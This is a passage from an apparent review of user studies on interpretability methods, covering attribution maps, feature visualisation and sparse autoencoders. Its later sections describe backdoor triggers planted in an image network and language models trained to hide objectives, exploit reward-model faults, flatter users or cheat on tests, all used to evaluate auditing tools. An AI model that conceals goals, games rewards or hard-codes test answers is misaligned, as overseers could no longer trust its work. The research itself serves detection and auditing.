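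| Method | Reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Step-by-step edits | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

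Only two of the 20 results were statistically significant: LIME on incomes (p = .014) and the prototype model in the counterfactual test (p = .032). With 20 results, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. But the margins of error are wide enough that most of the methods could still help by a useful amount.

An explanation can leave out what people need to predict a model's decision when the input changes. In one case, Anchor explained a positive decision about a film review by the presence of the word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the decision on an edited version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule applied only when "bittersweet" was present, so it didn't help them.

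Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the model made its decision. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. On reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The composite was among the highest-rated methods, but it did not clearly improve predictions.

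The design had two weaknesses. Participants always made their first predictions without explanations, so practice could account for some of the improvement. They also could not look back at the examples while making predictions, and some participants found the examples hard to remember. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a later design that alternates learning and testing to reduce the memory problem.

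### Knowing where a model looks

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided both weaknesses. Each participant took part in only one condition and could consult the training examples during the test. The study tested attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a decision, in three situations:

- A network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias.
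- A network distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which most people can't do, and participants had to learn its strategy.
- A network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when it went wrong.

Participants studied five images with the network's decisions, then predicted its decisions for seven new images without explanations. They did this three times. One group saw no maps. Another saw maps of what stands out in the picture, computed without using the network, to check whether any map would help by making people pay more attention. The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of 723.

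The utility of a method is roughly

utility = accuracy after training with the explanations / accuracy after training without them

averaged over the three sessions. A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. An asterisk marks a significant improvement.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
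| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Computed without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last session on huskies and wolves, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84% of the network's decisions, compared with 63% for those who had trained without maps. No method helped people predict the network's decisions about the foxes.

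Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method, and it was the only one with a significant benefit in two of the three situations. But Grad-CAM has a slightly higher average utility across all three, so the choice between them depends on whether one values consistency or the size of the benefit.

They also tested whether more faithful maps were more useful. Their measure of faithfulness, Deletion, removes the pixels that a map ranks as most important and records how far the network's score for its decision falls. Deletion scores did not predict which maps would help people, and some of the least useful maps scored among the most faithful. The researchers suggest that faithfulness might make explanations less useful, but six methods in three situations are too few to show this, and Deletion is only one way to measure faithfulness. Still, a developer who chose a map by its Deletion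 score could easily have chosen one that did little to help people.

The researchers' explanation for the foxes is that a map shows which part of an image the network responds to, but not which features of that part. If the map highlights snow, people can guess that snow matters. If it highlights a fox's ear, they still don't know whether the network responds to its shape, its size or the colour of its fur. In support, the researchers found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The same limitation could explain why people in the 2021 occlusion study gained nothing from blurring that revealed the important part of each exemplar. Explanations of units might supply the missing information, but the researchers did not test them.

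### Noticing a model's mistakes

Explanations could help people decide when to rely on a model. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 19 studies with 50 participants each. Most of the studies used a dataset of 200 bird species. The methods were Grad-CAM and three models designed to be interpretable: BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of an image, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare parts of the image with parts of training images.

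In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. With the other three methods, they accepted between 54% and 63% of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong. The study doesn't establish this, because no group judged predictions without explanations. Participants may have expected a computer program to be right most of the time.

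The main task avoided this problem by showing four possible species for the same photograph, each with its explanation but without its name. Participants had to pick the correct species and, in some studies, also say which one the model had chosen. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model's prediction | Method | Found the correct species | Found the model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grad-CAM | 71% | 69% |
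| Correct | BagNet | 46% | 50% |
| Wrong | Grad-CAM | 26% | 54% |
| Wrong | BagNet | 32% | 30% |

The third row gives separate results for predicting a model's choice and noticing its errors. When the model was wrong, people who saw Grad-CAM maps identified its choice 54% of the time, far more often than chance. But they identified the correct species no more often than chance, so what they had learnt about the model did not help them correct it.

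Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points for a high-risk use. After learning how they had done on the task, they rated their understanding of the method lower.

HIVE's comparison between methods is less secure. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the activation values on which prototype models base their decisions, and that people's fine-grained ratings of vague criteria are unreliable. Colin and colleagues object that HIVE simplified complicated explanations, because complexity is part of what makes an explanation hard to use. Participants evaluating ProtoTree, for example, had to follow only the last two steps of a decision that could take ten. These criticisms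 matter less for Grad-CAM, the method in the clearest result.

### Finding a planted trigger

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) came closer to the work of someone who inspects a model for flaws. They trained a ResNet-50 to make 12 specific mistakes, each set off by a trigger in the image. Some triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face or a green star, and others gave the whole image a texture, such as jellybeans or wood grain. The patches and textures caused the intended mistake in 82% to 100% of cases. The remaining four triggers were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada" in about 31% of cases.

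The researchers tested nine ways of generating images that push the network towards the wrong answer, including several versions of feature visualisation. For each method, 100 people saw ten images per trigger and chose the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

No single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average, and none worked for the textures. The methods that did best search for patterns that can fool the network in many different pictures. People who saw all the images together did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

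Casper and colleagues compared feature visualisations of individual neurons with visualisations of the class output. They doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer and picked the ten neurons that most increased the score of the wrong class. Visualisations of these neurons helped people less than visualisations of the class output. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that most of what these neurons respond to is unrelated to the trigger. So even a good explanation of each neuron might not have revealed the trigger. However, they did not measure how well people could predict these neurons' activations, so poor visualisations may also have contributed to the result.

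The test was easier than a real inspection. The researchers already knew which class each trigger produced and aimed the image generation at it, whereas an inspector would have to search 1,000 classes. Participants only had to recognise the trigger among eight options, and planted triggers tend to have unusually strong effects. But the researchers also caution that 12 triggers and one survey format are too little evidence to dismiss a method that did badly.

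Methods may rank differently on this task than in the forced-choice experiments. Natural exemplars did best in those experiments, but they can only show what the image collection contains. If no photograph in the collection has a green star pasted on it, exemplars can't reveal that trigger, but a synthetic image might.

### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a more open-ended problem. Developers often refine a language model using a reward model, a second network trained to imitate people's ratings of the language model's answers. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents that described 52 faults in reward models, such as giving recipes higher ratings if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded the language model for exploiting 47 of the faults.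 It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learnt a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

The teams knew only that the model might behave in worrying ways. A team succeeded if it explained how one odd behaviour resulted from the model's knowledge of these faults and identified more than 90% of them. The last column gives the total working time before a team discovered what the model knew.

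| Team | Access | Found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data and sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data and sparse autoencoders | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | Over 70 |

The only member of Team 1 to work on the problem gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and checked which sparse autoencoder features it activated. One feature responded to texts about faults in reward models, and the training texts that activated it included the invented documents. Explaining a unit by natural exemplars was useful in practice here.

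However, we can learn little from the comparison about how much the features contributed. Team 3 succeeded without them in a third of the time that Team 2 took with them. Team 4 lacked the training data and the weights as well as the features. Team 1 was selected for its speed. The organisers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the other members had woken up, so the organisers made this researcher a separate team.

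Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search by meaning would have led to the same documents as Team 1's feature, though in other cases the features worked better. The invented documents made up about one in 10,000 texts in the main collection and stated the crucial information explicitly, so the training data may have been unusually helpful.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a copy of the model that other researchers can test their tools on. But people who have read about the model's hidden objective can't take part in another blind audit.

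### Repeating the audit with AI agents

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the audit many times. Each of its 56 language models had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to admit it when questioned. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the behaviour.

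An agent that could only chat with the model found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many varied openings for the model to continue, and needed no access to the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Across the five tools that used activations, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model and fell slightly on the hardest.

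Features did help in one case. The agent discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with features related to AI policy and criticism of government. Two other tools that did not use activations succeeded in 15. The researchers had used this model while developing their tools, so the benefit may be smaller on an unfamiliar one.

The failures help explain why a correct description of a unit may not help. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the expected answers to the test cases. The autoencoder correctly identified a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested whether the model cheated. Forming the right suspicion is much harder than confirming it, and a forced-choice test of the feature would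 not measure the ability to form it. Other tools did harm by drawing attention to false leads.

These results concern AI agents, and human investigators might use the same features better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect informative tools to lead to successful investigations more often as agents improve. For now, their results suggest that evaluators should compare a tool with simple alternatives such as chat and varied prompts, which already reveal a lot.

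### Sparse autoencoder features against simple baselines

Researchers can also test whether features are useful without anyone reading their explanations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to detect, for example, whether a text mentions a living room. Developers could use probes to watch for dangerous behaviour. If sparse autoencoder features correspond to the concepts a model uses, probes based on a few of them should need less data and be harder to mislead.

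In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard kinds of classifier trained on the original activations.

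Trying enough autoencoders would eventually produce one that beat the standard methods by luck. To guard against this, the researchers simulated a developer who picks the best available method on one set of data and then measures its performance on another, both with and without feature probes among the options. With plenty of data, the developer chose feature probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without them.

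The researchers had expected features to help more under difficult conditions. To test this, they reduced the number of examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and deliberately mislabelled some examples. Features gave no consistent advantage in any of these tests. When the new texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, feature probes often did worse than a standard classifier.

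This is strong evidence against one practical use of current features, but it doesn't show that people can't understand them. The autoencoder calculates its features from the activations, so they contain no information the other classifiers lacked. Any advantage the features offered had to come from organising this information better.

Written descriptions of features did have some use. Feature probes performed poorly on changed texts in three tasks, so a language model ranked eight features for each task by how relevant their descriptions sounded. Keeping only the top-ranked feature improved the probe on two of the tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues also used features to find problems in datasets, but simpler methods achieved similar results. They cite a few earlier successes, including work that used features to remove a bias from a classifier.

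### Should basic research have to be useful?

Researchers who study units could reply that their work is basic science. Early cell biologists could cure few diseases, and demanding immediate benefits would have stopped work that later proved essential. On this view, a correct account of what a unit responds to is valuable in itself, and its uses may depend on tools that don't exist yet.

The reply is a convincing argument against requiring every method to already beat its competitors at a practical task. A method can fail such a test because nobody has learnt how to combine its explanations of many units, even if each one is accurate. Success at a task can also give a misleading impression of how much has been learnt about the model. Team 3 found the invented documents by two routes, one of which was a search for an invented person's name that revealed nothing about how the model worked.

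But the reply does not justify claims that a method is useful. A high unit score is weak evidence for practical claims, such as that a method will help detect deception or make models safer. Practical tasks also test scientific claims. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that a method that improves understanding should eventually improve performance on a task that is hard to fake. If researchers say that a unit makes a network mistake forks for cicadas, they should be able to predict which new photographs the network will get wrong. Repeated wrong predictions would be evidence against their explanation.

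### Connecting unit scores to success at a task

An experiment linking the two kinds of score would measure both for each explanation, because comparing the average scores of a few methods would not provide enough data.

Researchers could start with a network that contains planted triggers and, for each trigger, find a unit that can be switched off to prevent the mistake the trigger causes. They would then prepare explanations of different quality for that unit, such as nine natural exemplars, a single feature visualisation and, as a placebo, an explanation of an unrelated unit. One group of people would take the forced-choice test with these explanations, preferably with queries from the whole activation range. A second group would use the explanations to look for the trigger.

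The second group should have to produce an answer instead of choosing one from a list. Each person would receive one kind of explanation at random, then could select or edit a photograph to cause the mistake, and a program could check whether it worked. The experiment would mainly test whether explanations with higher forced-choice scores also lead more people to the trigger. Each comparison would concern a single trigger, so a difference could not arise because some triggers are easier to find.

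If 40% of people given the worse explanation found a trigger, compared with 55% of people given the better one, the researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need many triggers to find out how far the result generalises. With 100 triggers, an observed correlation of 0.4 between unit scores and success would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.55.

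Two further groups would make the result more informative. One would get no explanations but could spend the same time trying out images on the network, which would show whether the explanations were more useful than direct experimentation. The other would get explanations of all the units in a layer without knowing which one mattered. If people succeeded when shown the right unit but failed when given the whole layer, their difficulty would be finding the right unit, and better explanations of single units would do little to help.

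*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes algorithmic agents that learn to perform a task with an explanation, and compares their results with those of people in three use cases. Researchers could use such agents to discard unpromising explanations before recruiting participants, if they repeated the comparison with people for each new kind of task.
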